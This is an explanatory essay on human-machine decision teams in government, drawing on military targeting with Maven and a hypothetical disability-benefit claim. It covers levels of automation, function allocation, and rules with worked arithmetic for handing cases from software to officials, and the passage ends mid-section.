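# Human-machine teams in government decisions: which judgements stay with people, and why

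## Human-machine teams in government and the terms used for them

A human-machine team is one or more people and a software system that produce a decision together. Many government offices use such teams. Tax authorities, for example, use software to pick out returns for an inspector to audit, and border agencies use it to flag travellers for an officer to question. The software mostly sorts, predicts and recommends, while an official keeps the legal power to decide. How much the official actually decides varies widely, and most of the field's terms describe this variation. Two decisions, one military and one civil, will illustrate these terms.

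### An air strike and a benefit claim

The strike passes through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command-and-control software. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, traces it to a 2017 Pentagon project that sorted drone footage. Every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs American military operations) used it by September 2026, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

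Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the American targeting process in six steps, based on an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. A commander asks for options. An intelligence staff builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets to available munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what the strikes would entail. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and an operations staff uses the plan to write orders for flying units.

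Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. Its models classify objects and attach a confidence score to each detection, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. For a target that staff have formally identified, such as a building that houses an enemy headquarters, the system proposes weapons and ranked courses of action and picks out the friendly unit best placed to strike. An officer reviews all this and either authorises the strike or sends it up for further approval.

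*Targeting* (Van Hoofstat, 2018) shows what the staff add in a sample target card for a headquarters in Tripoli. The card lists the bomb (a Mk-82), the desired effect ("neutralize"), the kinds of intelligence behind the entry and the military purpose, which is to weaken the enemy's ability to command attacks on civilians. It also gives a collateral damage rating of 5, the level that calls for a casualty estimate, and two figures, 250 and 12, which appear to be the expected casualties by day and by night. A restriction below these figures allows an attack only at night. Briefing slides from the US Joint Staff place this kind of estimate just before the commander's decision, so the commander sees it before signing.

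The benefit claim is invented and simplified from ordinary practice. A warehouse worker with a damaged spine applies for a disability benefit. Software fetches her earnings record and medical files, picks out the diagnoses and test results from several hundred pages, and estimates how likely the claim is to meet the legal test. A caseworker reads the file, asks a doctor for an opinion where the evidence conflicts, and decides whether she can hold a job despite pain that comes and goes. Once the caseworker signs, a payment system sends the money each month without anyone at the agency needing to act.

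### Four stages, each with its own setting

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work of making and carrying out a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from not at all to fully.

In the strike, the machine's share of the work is largest at the start. More than 179 data feeds flow into Maven, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), and no staff could read them all. Analysis is also heavily automated. At the third stage the software ranks the options and a person chooses, and at the fourth, people carry out the attack. In the benefit office, software gathers the information and does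 some of the analysis, the caseworker makes the choice almost unaided, and payment is fully automated. A single label such as "automated" or "human-controlled" would describe either system poorly, because the level of automation at one stage has little to do with the level at the others.

Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An analyst who once watched drone video now checks the detections that software has made in it, which requires a different kind of attention.

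### Levels of automation and the loop

For the degree of automation, the usual reference is older. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were writing about people who steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They described ten levels, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it. Six of them give the idea:

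| Level | The computer's part | The same level in a benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None in the decision | The caseworker reads the file and decides |
| 4 | Selects one action, which the person may or may not take | The screen proposes an award; the caseworker writes the decision |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | One click on "approve" sends the letter and starts the payments |
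| 6 | Selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it | The award goes out on Friday unless the caseworker halts it |
| 7 | Does the whole job, then informs the person | The caseworker gets a list of last week's awards |
| 10 | Determines whether to act, acts, and reports only if its own program calls for it | Awards and refusals go out and no caseworker need ever see them |

The more familiar "loop" terms correspond to parts of this scale. With a human in the loop (level 5), the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop (level 6), the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop (level 7 and above), no person can step in before the action takes effect. At these levels, a caseworker who reads last week's list can correct an error only after the claimant has received the letter.

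Decision support, the class below level 5, is software that informs or recommends but does not carry out the decision. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) puts Maven in this class. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that commanders can identify a target and select the means to attack it by clicking on a screen, "all from one system". People still fly the aircraft and launch the missiles, but the arrangement comes closer to level 5 as the software writes more of the order after somebody clicks.

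Being on the loop can mean answering for a system that nearly always runs without help. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more posts with very high responsibility and very little to do.

The scale's single line from 1 to 10 wrongly suggests that every gain in automation takes some control away from the person. Software that gathers better evidence may help a caseworker decide without reducing their freedom to do so. Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The loop terms are also incomplete, because they usually describe only the last step of a decision. A commander who is "in the loop" may approve a launch without having taken part in the analysis that put the building on the target list.

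### Prediction and judgement

Another distinction, between prediction and judgement, applies across the stages. A prediction is an estimate of an unknown fact, such as whether a vehicle is hostile or how many people sleep in a building. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much, so that a prediction can lead to a choice. On the Tripoli card, 250 and 12 are predictions. A commander who decides that damaging the headquarters would justify twelve casualties is making a judgement, which a better estimate of the number could not replace.

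A little arithmetic shows how the two fit together. Let *p* be the probability that a vehicle is hostile, *W* the harm of striking a harmless vehicle, and *M* the harm of letting a hostile one go. Striking carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*W*, and holding fire carries *pM*. Striking does less harm only when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

A commander who thinks a wrongful strike is nineteen times as bad as a missed target should therefore want 95% confidence before striking, while one who thinks the two errors are equally bad should want just over 50%. If the same software gives both commanders an estimate of 80%, the first holds fire and the second strikes. By the same reasoning, if wrongly refusing a disabled person is three times as bad as wrongly paying a fit one, a benefit office should pay once the chance that the claim is sound exceeds 25%.

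These weights are invented, and real law fixes some of them in advance. A caseworker, for example, may not choose their own standard of proof. But the formula does show that any cut-off contains a judgement, even if nobody made it deliberately. If Maven shows an officer only the detections above some confidence score, whoever set that score has in effect already weighed missed targets against false ones. That person may have been an engineer at a contractor who chose the score months earlier and thought of it as a technical setting.

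### What a human approval leaves open

According to Defense One, Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Even if that is true of every strike, it leaves much unsettled.

Suppose two officers each have the headquarters on their screens. One opens the intelligence reports, asks why the confidence score is so high, rejects the top-ranked option because of the apartment block next door, and approves the third. That officer has made a decision. The other glances at the top-ranked option and accepts it, which only ratifies a choice that was complete when it reached the screen. Both officers were in the loop, and the log may show a name, a time and an approval for each.

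Manson describes a real case like the second officer's. An army targeter who was sceptical of the system at first ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little view of why the machine had flagged them. The tendency to follow a machine's output even against other evidence is called automation bias. The targeter was accepting candidates, not ordering strikes, but a commander later in the process could reasonably take his acceptance as a sign that somebody had checked them.

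Part of the worry is how little time people would have for each decision. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour* quotes a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, which gave the ultimate goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. That is one every 3.6 seconds. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe an army demonstration in which a team of 20 using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Critics told a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that targeting may now happen faster than people can check it, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

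These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The figure of 1,000 an hour was only a goal. The White House count for Iran, more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, comes to about 340 a day across a whole command, and it doesn't show how long any officer spent on each target. Some of the speed is also harmless, because much of the old process consisted of fetching data, matching munitions and waiting for permission. The Georgetown report called that process "riddled with inefficiencies and the potential for errors". An officer spared that work could in principle spend the time on the decision, but a strike count doesn't show whether officers do.

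Even a careful approval can rest on false information. On 28 February 2026 a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people. The preliminary American finding was that intelligence records still showed the building as part of the military base next door, although a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Klare writes that it is unclear whether AI played any part, and officials blamed human error. Whether the error comes from a person or a machine, someone who approves a strike on a building they believe is a barracks has not decided to strike a school.

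A NATO working group tried to define what real control would require. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, Boardman and Butcher concluded in 2019 that the person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. The officer who read the reports plausibly had all five, while the one who clicked may have had only the freedom to refuse.

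### How the word "team" arrived

Whether a person who clicks "accept" belongs to a human-machine team depends on which definition is used. The idea of AI as a teammate goes back at least to a 1995 paper by Taylor and Reising. In defence, the phrase "human-machine teaming" became common through Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense. A Pentagon article of November 2015 reported that he called it the future of defence technology. People usually pictured a pilot directing a few uncrewed aircraft. In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) considered that picture too narrow. They urged the Pentagon to include software with no physical form, such as Maven, arguing that most interactions between people and AI involve such software.

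Research on people working with automation has long covered hospitals, factories and emergency services as well as armies, but civil government uses other terms for much the same arrangement. A benefits agency that buys a scoring tool is more likely to call it "decision support", and legislators tend to write of "human oversight".

A UK government concept note of May 2024 uses the military term broadly. Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle wrote it as background for work on future command, and the defence ministry's doctrine centre released it unedited. Walker and Smeddle place decisions on a continuum from human-only to fully autonomous. In the middle, people supply context, goals and constraints while machines process data, find patterns and generate recommendations. Where a decision falls depends on factors such as time, law, risk and trust. They also think human cognition is better suited to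 uncertainty and AI to complex analysis. Such claims about how to divide the work have a long history.

The US National Academies committee set a stricter test. It adopted a definition that requires people and AI systems to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task, and added that the members must depend on one another, so a soldier's map or helmet does not count. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling software a teammate because the word may mislead users about what the software can do. He prefers "supertools", which he argues would make it clearer that people remain in control. The committee agreed that his argument had merit and that current AI fell well short of a good teammate. It kept the word because it describes what designers should aim for, and denied that calling people and AI a team gives them equal authority. The software that scores the warehouse worker's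 claim is probably a tool under the committee's test, but under the looser definition it and the caseworker are a team, since the decision draws on both.

Loose use of the term "human-AI team" makes the research harder to apply. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers by features such as who leads and how far each member's work depends on the others', and found five distinct kinds of team. In one study, a person and an AI used facial recognition to decide who could enter a building. In another, two people and an AI flew a reconnaissance mission to take photographs. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over easily from one kind to another, so an agency that wants to know whether its caseworkers will do better with a scoring tool has reason to check first which kind of team an experiment tested.

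## How designers divide the work between people and machines

Function allocation means deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. Engineers and psychologists have proposed methods for this since about 1950, but they disagree about what the choice should depend on. Applying each method to the warehouse worker's disability claim is a fair way to compare them.

### Matching each task to the better performer

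In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board was planning a new air traffic control system and needed to know how much of it to automate. To answer this, Fitts and nine other psychologists compared people with the machines of the day. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) lists six abilities in which people seemed better and five in which machines did.

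| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
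| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who followed the list literally would automate whatever falls in the right-hand column and leave the rest to people. Software would compute the warehouse worker's award from her earnings record while processing thousands of other claims. The caseworker would decide whether someone whose pain comes and goes could keep a job. In 1951 the caseworker would also have had to find the one test result that mattered among several hundred pages, because recalling relevant facts was a human strength. Software now does much of that work. Fitts allowed for such changes, writing that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might build.

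Fitts described judgement as drawing on experiences that are similar to the present situation but not identical. An air traffic controller facing a new kind of emergency can draw on other emergencies he has lived through or heard about. A machine of that period would attempt only the kinds of solution its designer had planned for. So the less of a system's work its designers had reduced to fixed procedures, the more the system needed people. This is an early form of the argument for giving people the unpredictable cases.

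The psychologists proposed that machines should monitor people, rather than people monitoring machines. People grow bored and inattentive when they have little to do, and a controller who hasn't been following the traffic can't make a sensible decision when the equipment fails. Equipment might, for instance, prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. In a benefit office designed this way, the caseworker would decide the claim and the software would hold back any letter that applied last year's earnings limit.

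### What automation does to the rest of the job

Fitts's list later became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that no such list, however refined, could help people and automation work together. Like Parasuraman and colleagues, they held that automating one task changes the rest of the job and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, whereas such lists assume that the rest stays the same. They thought designers should ask how to make people and automation "get along together" rather than who does what.

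If the benefits agency has software read the medical files and leaves the decision to the caseworker, her decision becomes harder, even though only the reading was formally reassigned. When she read the files herself, she could learn, for example, that the surgeon and the family doctor disagreed about when the injury began. With only a one-page summary, she has to assess the summary as well as the claimant.

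In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) found the same trouble in industrial plants, where automation could increase the problems with the human operator when designers left the operator to handle abnormal conditions. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the field that Fitts helped to found for having wanted people to perform more reliably, like the machines it compared them to.

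De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They point out that it predicts fairly well what designers do, since they give routine work to machines and leave diagnosis and planning to people. They also show that the 1951 psychologists anticipated several later criticisms, including the worry that a pilot who relies on the autopilot will lose the skill of flying by hand. And they complain, with some justice, that theories of cooperation don't give an engineer a way to decide whether to automate a given function.

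But De Winter and Dodou defend the list only as a scientific theory that explains allocations people have already made, and say its purpose is not to guide engineering decisions. An agency about to buy software wants that guidance. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

### Moving tasks towards people as uncertainty grows

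*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) gives the clearest explanation of why unpredictable decisions should go to people. Cummings, an engineer, wanted something better than the list to teach her students. She began with the researcher Jens Rasmussen's scheme, which sorted human behaviour into skill, rule and knowledge, and added a fourth level, expertise, and a second dimension, uncertainty. She calls a situation uncertain when nobody can determine it precisely, often because information is missing or degraded.

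| Level | Cummings's example or description from flying | A counterpart in the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Holding heading, altitude and airspeed | Copying figures from a payslip into the record |
| Rule | Finding and following the procedure for an engine warning light | Testing earnings against the legal limit |
| Knowledge | Choosing to ditch in a river after losing both engines | Working out whether the claimant could do some other job |
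| Expertise | Handling failures under vastly different conditions | Deciding a claim that rests on a barely described disease |

She starts with the lowest level, skill. In a skilled action, the pilot repeatedly compares the aircraft's actual state with the intended one and corrects the difference. She argues that machines should do this work because a computer with good sensors does it faster than a person, who has a lag of about half a second and struggles to stay focused for more than 20 to 30 minutes.

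Rules of the form "if this, then that" are already close to a program, but recognising which rule applies is harder to automate. A computer follows a procedure more consistently than a person does, but it has to choose the procedure from its sensor data. Algorithms that search for a best solution are also what Cummings calls brittle, because they can take into account only the measurable variables that their designers thought critical. For example, a route planner that has no data about an accident will send a driver into the queue behind it.

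Uncertainty makes both problems worse, because more of what matters is missing from the program. It also makes the best solution unclear when weather or an enemy's movements keep changing the situation, and a sound plan made quickly may be more useful than an optimal one based on wrong assumptions.

At the knowledge level, a person uses a mental model of how things behave to predict what will happen. Cummings's example is the captain of US Airways flight 1549 in 2009, who had to choose between landing at a nearby airport and landing on the Hudson River, and chose the river. Experts can do more because they have used their knowledge under many different conditions. In her view, a pilot who has dealt with many system failures is more of an expert than one who has flown as many hours without any.

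Two things can move a task towards people: the kind of thinking it requires and the uncertainty around it. The levels overlap, and uncertainty can move a task from software to a person. Checking the warehouse worker's earnings against the limit is rule-following, and software can do it if her employer filed complete records. If a cousin also paid her in cash, someone has to ask questions to complete the same check.

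The argument assumes that the machine can use only the variables its designers foresaw, and that the person knows something the sensors have missed or can at least reason about what they might have missed. It also assumes that the person is an expert, which takes years of practice in situations where things went wrong, and that the designer knows in advance where the uncertainty will be. Cummings was writing about the technology of 2014, when surgical robots were still remote-controlled instruments and driverless cars could barely interpret a traffic officer's gestures.

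### Giving estimates to machines and values to people

Another approach divides the work by the steps of a decision. In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, US Air Force officers DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021) describe four steps: list the alternatives, define the possible results of each, estimate how likely each result is, and decide how much each result is worth. They would give the first three to machines, with occasional human input, and keep the fourth for people. In the terms used earlier, machines would do the prediction and people the judgement.

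They illustrate the fourth step with a commander who assigns 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. Destroying one carrier and losing no jets scores 1,000, and so does destroying two carriers and losing two jets (2 × 1,000 − 2 × 500). If the commander strongly prefers one of these outcomes, the points don't reflect her values and she should change them. Once the points reflect her values, the software can weigh every option by its likely results and act in her absence.

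For the disability claim, the software would list the options (award, refuse, award for two years and review, order a new examination) and estimate how each might turn out. People would decide how much weight each outcome gets, such as counting a wrongful refusal as three times as bad as a wrongful payment. In a benefits system, those people are more likely to be legislators than caseworkers.

On uncertainty, the officers and Cummings appear to disagree. She would move an uncertain case towards a person, while they call people poor judges of probability, who go by the examples that come to mind instead of by how often an event has happened. Both can be right. A machine's estimate tends to be better where it rests on many similar past cases, and a situation that nobody has met before offers no such record. A designer therefore has to ask how good the data are separately from how hard the value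 judgement is, and the answers can combine in four ways:

- **Good data, settled values.** An agency works out a monthly payment from a complete earnings record. Software can do the whole job.
- **Good data, disputed values.** A council has too few home-care places for people whose needs it has documented well. Software can predict who will end up in hospital without care, but officials have to decide who comes first.
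- **Poor data, settled values.** A tax office faces a new kind of identity fraud. Nobody disputes that an impostor should get nothing, and so clear a rule makes automation tempting. It would be a mistake until investigators have collected enough cases for the software to recognise the fraud.
- **Poor data, disputed values.** A health ministry must decide whether to close schools in the first week of an unknown disease. People have to make this decision, and software can do little more than organise the reports.

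The points system also has a weakness in unpredictable cases, because weights that a commander sets in advance reflect her judgement only about situations she roughly imagined. If she gave a jet a value of −500 with a certain number of jets in mind, she might value it differently when she is down to her last two.

Putting values into numbers may also change which values count. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), Peter Layton argues that AI decision support favours whatever is easy to measure. He suggests this could push armies towards wars of attrition, though he calls his example from Ukraine "conceivable, but unprovable". Similarly, the benefit office can score how many kilograms the claimant can lift much more easily than whether any employer would put up with her unpredictable absences.

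### Designing for mutual dependence

All these methods assume that the work can be divided into separate tasks. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, start with how those tasks depend on each other. They point to American defence investments in autonomy that raised operating costs instead of lowering them. They argue that technology that ignores how people work can make a job harder, so that it takes more staff, training and expertise. Such systems lack "teaming intelligence", which they define, as quoted by the National Academies committee, as the knowledge, skills and strategies for managing interdependence.

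A designer who follows this approach asks what each party needs from the other at every step. The committee cites NASA research that gives three requirements. People and automation must exchange information about goals and reasons, the automation must show what it is doing and why, and the operator must be able to reassign functions while the work is under way. Cummings's example of the river landing fits this approach. When an Airbus A320 loses both engines, its flight computer trims the aircraft and calculates the best gliding speed, which is difficult for a pilot to hold by hand. The captain was free to choose where to land partly because of that help.

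For the disability claim, software built this way would link each line of its summary to a page in the file and mark the places where the doctors disagree. The caseworker could mark a diagnosis as out of date and see how the estimate changed. The software might also flag that nobody had examined the claimant for three years. The caseworker and the software would both contribute to the analysis, and by taking part the caseworker would learn enough to decide properly.

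This answers Dekker and Woods's criticism better than any list does, but the design is harder to specify in a contract and the result is harder to audit. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) note in *Addressing the Synergy Gap* that when a decision emerges from a complex exchange between people and AI, it is hard to trace who contributed what. That matters in government, where a claimant who loses may demand the reasons and the name of whoever is answerable for them.

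### People as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that people should treat opaque systems, meaning those whose path from input to output nobody can follow, somewhat as a military handler treats a dog. The handler can't see into the dog's mind and knows it may misbehave, but learns from long acquaintance when that is likely. It is the handler's job to decide when to take off the leash. Wood therefore holds one person, the system's handler, responsible for what the system does.

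Wood argues that trust comes more from familiarity than from transparency. A pet owner may trust the animal more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing far less about why it behaves as it does. Wood therefore wants handlers to be present from the training stage, so that they see what data the system learns from and which mistakes it makes. They would also deliberately try to trick it, and after a deployment they would help technicians find out what went wrong. An agency that followed this approach would have caseworkers feed the software misleading files for months before any real claimant depended on it.

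Wood concentrates on war and acknowledges where the comparison between dogs and machines fails. A fault in networked software can appear in many machines at once, unlike a dog's mistake. Handlers may also grow too attached. Wood cites a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot, even though robots are meant to spare soldiers such risks.

He calls the proposal a sketch and offers no trial showing that handlers' instincts about AI are reliable. They may not be, because a handler keeps the same dog, while a supplier can replace an AI model overnight and make experience with the old one misleading. Most agencies also buy software that someone else has already trained. And a caseworker with 60 claims a day could be blamed for faults that no amount of familiarity with the software would have revealed.

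### When giving people the hard cases pays

Giving people the tasks that are hard for machines makes sense only if those tasks are easier for people, and often they aren't. In 2009 ice disabled the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, and the false readings left its pilots with the kind of uncertainty that Cummings assigns to human experts. The aircraft crashed, and Cummings explains that the pilots had not gained the knowledge or expertise to cope. Fitts had observed that people vary greatly under extreme stress, and that some break down completely.

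Automation can also erode the human expertise it depends on. If software settles nine claims in ten, caseworkers see only the unusual ones, and a newcomer who has never decided an ordinary back injury claim has little to compare an unusual one with.

The division of work also changes over time. De Winter and Dodou quote a paradox from the psychologist James Reason, that a machine should do any task someone can describe exactly, and people get only what nobody can describe. On that view, the human share shrinks as designers come to understand more tasks. Machine learning has reduced it further, because software can now learn a task from examples even when nobody has managed to write rules for it. In 2011 de Winter and Dodou already counted this as a form of inductive reasoning, an ability that Fitts had assigned to people.

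Current systems also make it harder to assume that a machine uses only the variables its designers foresaw. A large language model can read a specialist's letter about a condition that no benefits designer had heard of and draft arguments for and against the claim. Maven's ranked courses of action are plans, which belong to the knowledge level in Cummings's scheme. These abilities don't make the output reliable, and Wood expects trained systems to keep having trouble in unfamiliar environments. But an agency designing an office to last ten years shouldn't assume that machines can't handle anything new.

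A person's more durable advantages come from their position. One is having information that the machine lacks. For example, a caseworker may have seen a claimant stand up four times during a half-hour interview, which no file records. Turchi and colleagues advise designers to ask how much the information available to people and to machines overlaps. If the caseworker and the software have only the same file, designers have little reason to expect the caseworker to do better on the cases where the software failed.

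Turchi and colleagues also ask how hard it is for each party to get new information. A caseworker who can phone the surgeon or order an examination has another advantage here, though it will shrink wherever agencies allow software to send such requests too.

Simple arithmetic shows what these advantages are worth. Let *m* be the share of the hard cases that the machine would get wrong, *h* the share that the person would get wrong, *L* the harm of an error and *c* the cost of the person's time per case. Giving the cases to the person pays when

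(*m* − *h*)*L* > *c*.

Suppose the software would get 30 out of 100 hard claims wrong. A caseworker who spends an hour on each, using the same file, gets 28 wrong, so the office spends 50 hours for every error it avoids. If she spends another half-hour on each claim calling a doctor and gets only 15 wrong, the office spends 10 hours per error avoided. These figures are invented, but they show why overall accuracy is a poor guide to dividing the work, since a caseworker who is excellent on ordinary claims may do no better than the software on hard ones.

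The third advantage people have is the authority to decide which values take priority, and it doesn't depend on their accuracy. In a government, somebody the public can question and remove should choose who gets the last home-care place. A council can set its priorities once and let software apply them, but when a case raises a conflict the council never considered, an official has to decide it and needs the legal power to depart from the general rule.

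An official can have any of these advantages and still be unable to use them. The National Academies committee judged that a human-AI team will outperform both the person and the AI working alone only if people can understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, use its output to make accurate decisions, and control it in time. A caseworker who has full authority over a claim but only four minutes to decide it and nobody to call for advice meets few of those conditions.

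## How individual cases are passed from the machine to a person

After an agency decides which kinds of work suit its caseworkers, it still has to sort individual cases as they arrive. Two back injury claims can look alike on the first page, though one is routine and the other depends on a doubtful medical report. The agency needs a rule for when to make a hand-off, which passes a case from the machine to a person for decision.

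### The rule for one case

The test for a whole class of hard cases also works for a single file, if *m* and *h* are the machine's and the official's chances of error on that file. With *L* still the cost of an error and *c* that of a review, the file should go to the official when

(*m* − *h*)*L* > *c*.

The left side is the average harm a review prevents. If a wrong decision costs £2,000 and an official would cut the chance of one from 16% to 8%, a review is worth up to £160.

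To estimate *m*, the agency can run the software on old claims it was not trained on, group similar files, and calculate the error rate in each group. Many systems also attach a confidence score to each output. If the scores are reliable, *m* is 100% minus the score.

Estimating *h* takes more work. Experienced staff can decide a random sample of old claims again, without seeing the first decision, and compare the results. Appeals are a poor substitute because claimants contest refusals but seldom contest money they should not have received. The estimate also has to come from files like the one in question, decided in the time officials actually have.

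The cost of an error, *L*, is a value judgement. The cost of a review, *c*, includes the official's time and the claimant's wait, though agencies can easily leave out the wait. For *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), Das, Ahmed and colleagues read posts by visa applicants on Canadian immigration forums. One writer was expecting a baby in November and didn't know whether her parents would get visas in time to help. Such posts can't show how common these troubles are, but they show that a slow review can do harm even when the answer is right.

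### Ten thousand claims

Suppose that software sorts 10,000 disability claims into clear and doubtful ones, with these invented error rates:

| | Claims | Software's errors | Officials' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8,000 | 1%, or 80 claims | 6%, or 480 claims |
| Doubtful | 2,000 | 16%, or 320 claims | 8%, or 160 claims |

Software alone makes 400 errors and officials alone make 640. If the software decides the clear claims and officials decide the doubtful ones, the total falls to 240. This is synergy, because the team does better than either could alone. If officials took over the clear claims as well, the synergy would be lost, because they would add 400 errors, perhaps by miscopying figures out of boredom.

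If the agency has staff for only 1,000 reviews, half the doubtful claims stay with the software and the total is 320. The agency could improve on that by reviewing the 1,000 files where *m* − *h* is largest, rather than those where *m* is largest. If a claim rests on a poorly understood disease, the software might be wrong 45% of the time and the official 44%, so a review would achieve almost nothing.

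Suppose clinics adopt a new medical form and the software misreads it. Its error rate on "clear" claims rises from 1% to 5%, and the hand-off now leaves 560 errors, 400 of them in claims that no official sees. The software doesn't flag these claims because it still rates them as clear.

Knowing the new error rate wouldn't be enough to fix this. The software's 5% is still lower than the officials' 6%, so sending all 8,000 clear claims to officials would raise the total number of errors back to 640. The agency has to find out which claims have the new errors. If all 320 are in 400 claims that use the new form, passing just those 400 to officials reduces the total to 260.

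A random check of clear claims could reveal the problem. In a sample of 200, an official should find about two software errors at the old error rate and ten at the new one. But an official working alone would get about twelve of the 200 wrong, more than the software at either rate, so a second official has to settle each disagreement with the software.

### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

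A confidence score is useful for hand-offs only if it is calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches accuracy. A calibrated system gets 90% of the claims it decides with 90% confidence right. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) formally defines calibration relative to a grouping of cases. Within each group, the confidence in an answer must equal the average probability of that answer.

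Whether calibrated scores help with hand-offs depends on how the claims are grouped. The software in the example is right on 96% of all claims. If it gave every claim a score of 96%, the scores would be calibrated across all claims but useless for hand-offs, because clear and doubtful claims would look the same. Scores of 99% for the clear claims and 84% for the doubtful ones would also be calibrated, and the agency could use them to decide which files to pass to a person.

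Finer groups improve hand-offs, but their calibration is harder to check because each group needs enough cases with known answers. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that calibration can be difficult to verify even for moderately fine groups. Calibration can also lapse. After the clinics change their form, the software still gives clear claims 99% confidence but is right on only 95% of them.

Deciding whether to pass a claim to an official requires comparing how reliable the machine is on that claim (*m*) with how reliable the official would be (*h*). Even a perfectly calibrated score gives only *m*, so an agency that sends officials every claim scored below 90% has ignored *h*.

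### Training a model to defer

A method called learning to defer estimates both. Its training data consist of past cases, each with the file, the right answer and the answer that a person gave. One part of the system, the classifier, learns to predict the right answer. Another, the rejector, learns to estimate how likely the person is to be right. The case goes to the person when

P(person is right, given the file) > P(classifier's best answer is right, given the file).

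This is the same as *m* > *h*, so it is the hand-off rule when reviews are free and all errors are equally harmful. An agency would have to put *L* and *c* back in.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the rejector, the component that decides which cases go to a person, must distinguish cases finely enough to identify those the person would judge better. This becomes harder the more finely the expert can distinguish cases. At the extreme, a rejector that could predict exactly when a caseworker would be right might contain so much of her knowledge that the agency no longer needed her.

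The method has more trouble when the person knows something that isn't in the file. Suppose a batch of claims have files that look identical, and the classifier is right on 85% of them. In half of the claims, the claimant's difficulty is obvious at the interview, and the caseworker is right 95% of the time. In the other half nothing shows, and she is right 65% of the time. Her average is 80%, so the rejector leaves the whole batch with the software. Sending her only the first half would raise overall accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the rejector can't learn to do this from the files, however much it is trained, because the files in both halves look the same.

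This is awkward, because private information is one of the best reasons for involving a person at all. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that in such cases it is more natural to combine the two answers than to choose between them. One existing method counts how often the person gives each answer when each answer is true, then uses Bayes' rule to adjust the model's probabilities. Say the software gives a claim a 60% chance of being valid and the caseworker would refuse it. If she refuses 10% of valid claims and 80% of invalid ones, the chance that this claim is valid falls to

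(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 16%.

The formula for combining the two answers assumes that, among cases with the same true answer, the person's answer doesn't depend on the software's. If both have used the same evidence, the formula counts it twice. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on 28,997 classifications of photographs by 145 people, who saw the same pictures as the software. The best-calibrated classifier never produced the best combined answers. In a second test, the classifier had images of skin lesions, while a simulated person had only the patient's age and sex and the position of the lesion. Better calibration did improve the combined answers in that test. But they checked their results on deferral only by proof and small simulations, and no agency officials took part. Combining answers also requires a person to judge every case, so it gives up most of the labour saved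 by handing over only some cases.

### When the person decides what to hand over

A case can also start with a person, who passes it to software that acts without further review. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, ask how to design such software. They assume that the person and the machine each have only part of the relevant information, so each treats some cases as identical when they differ. The person passes on a kind of case whenever the machine does better on it on average.

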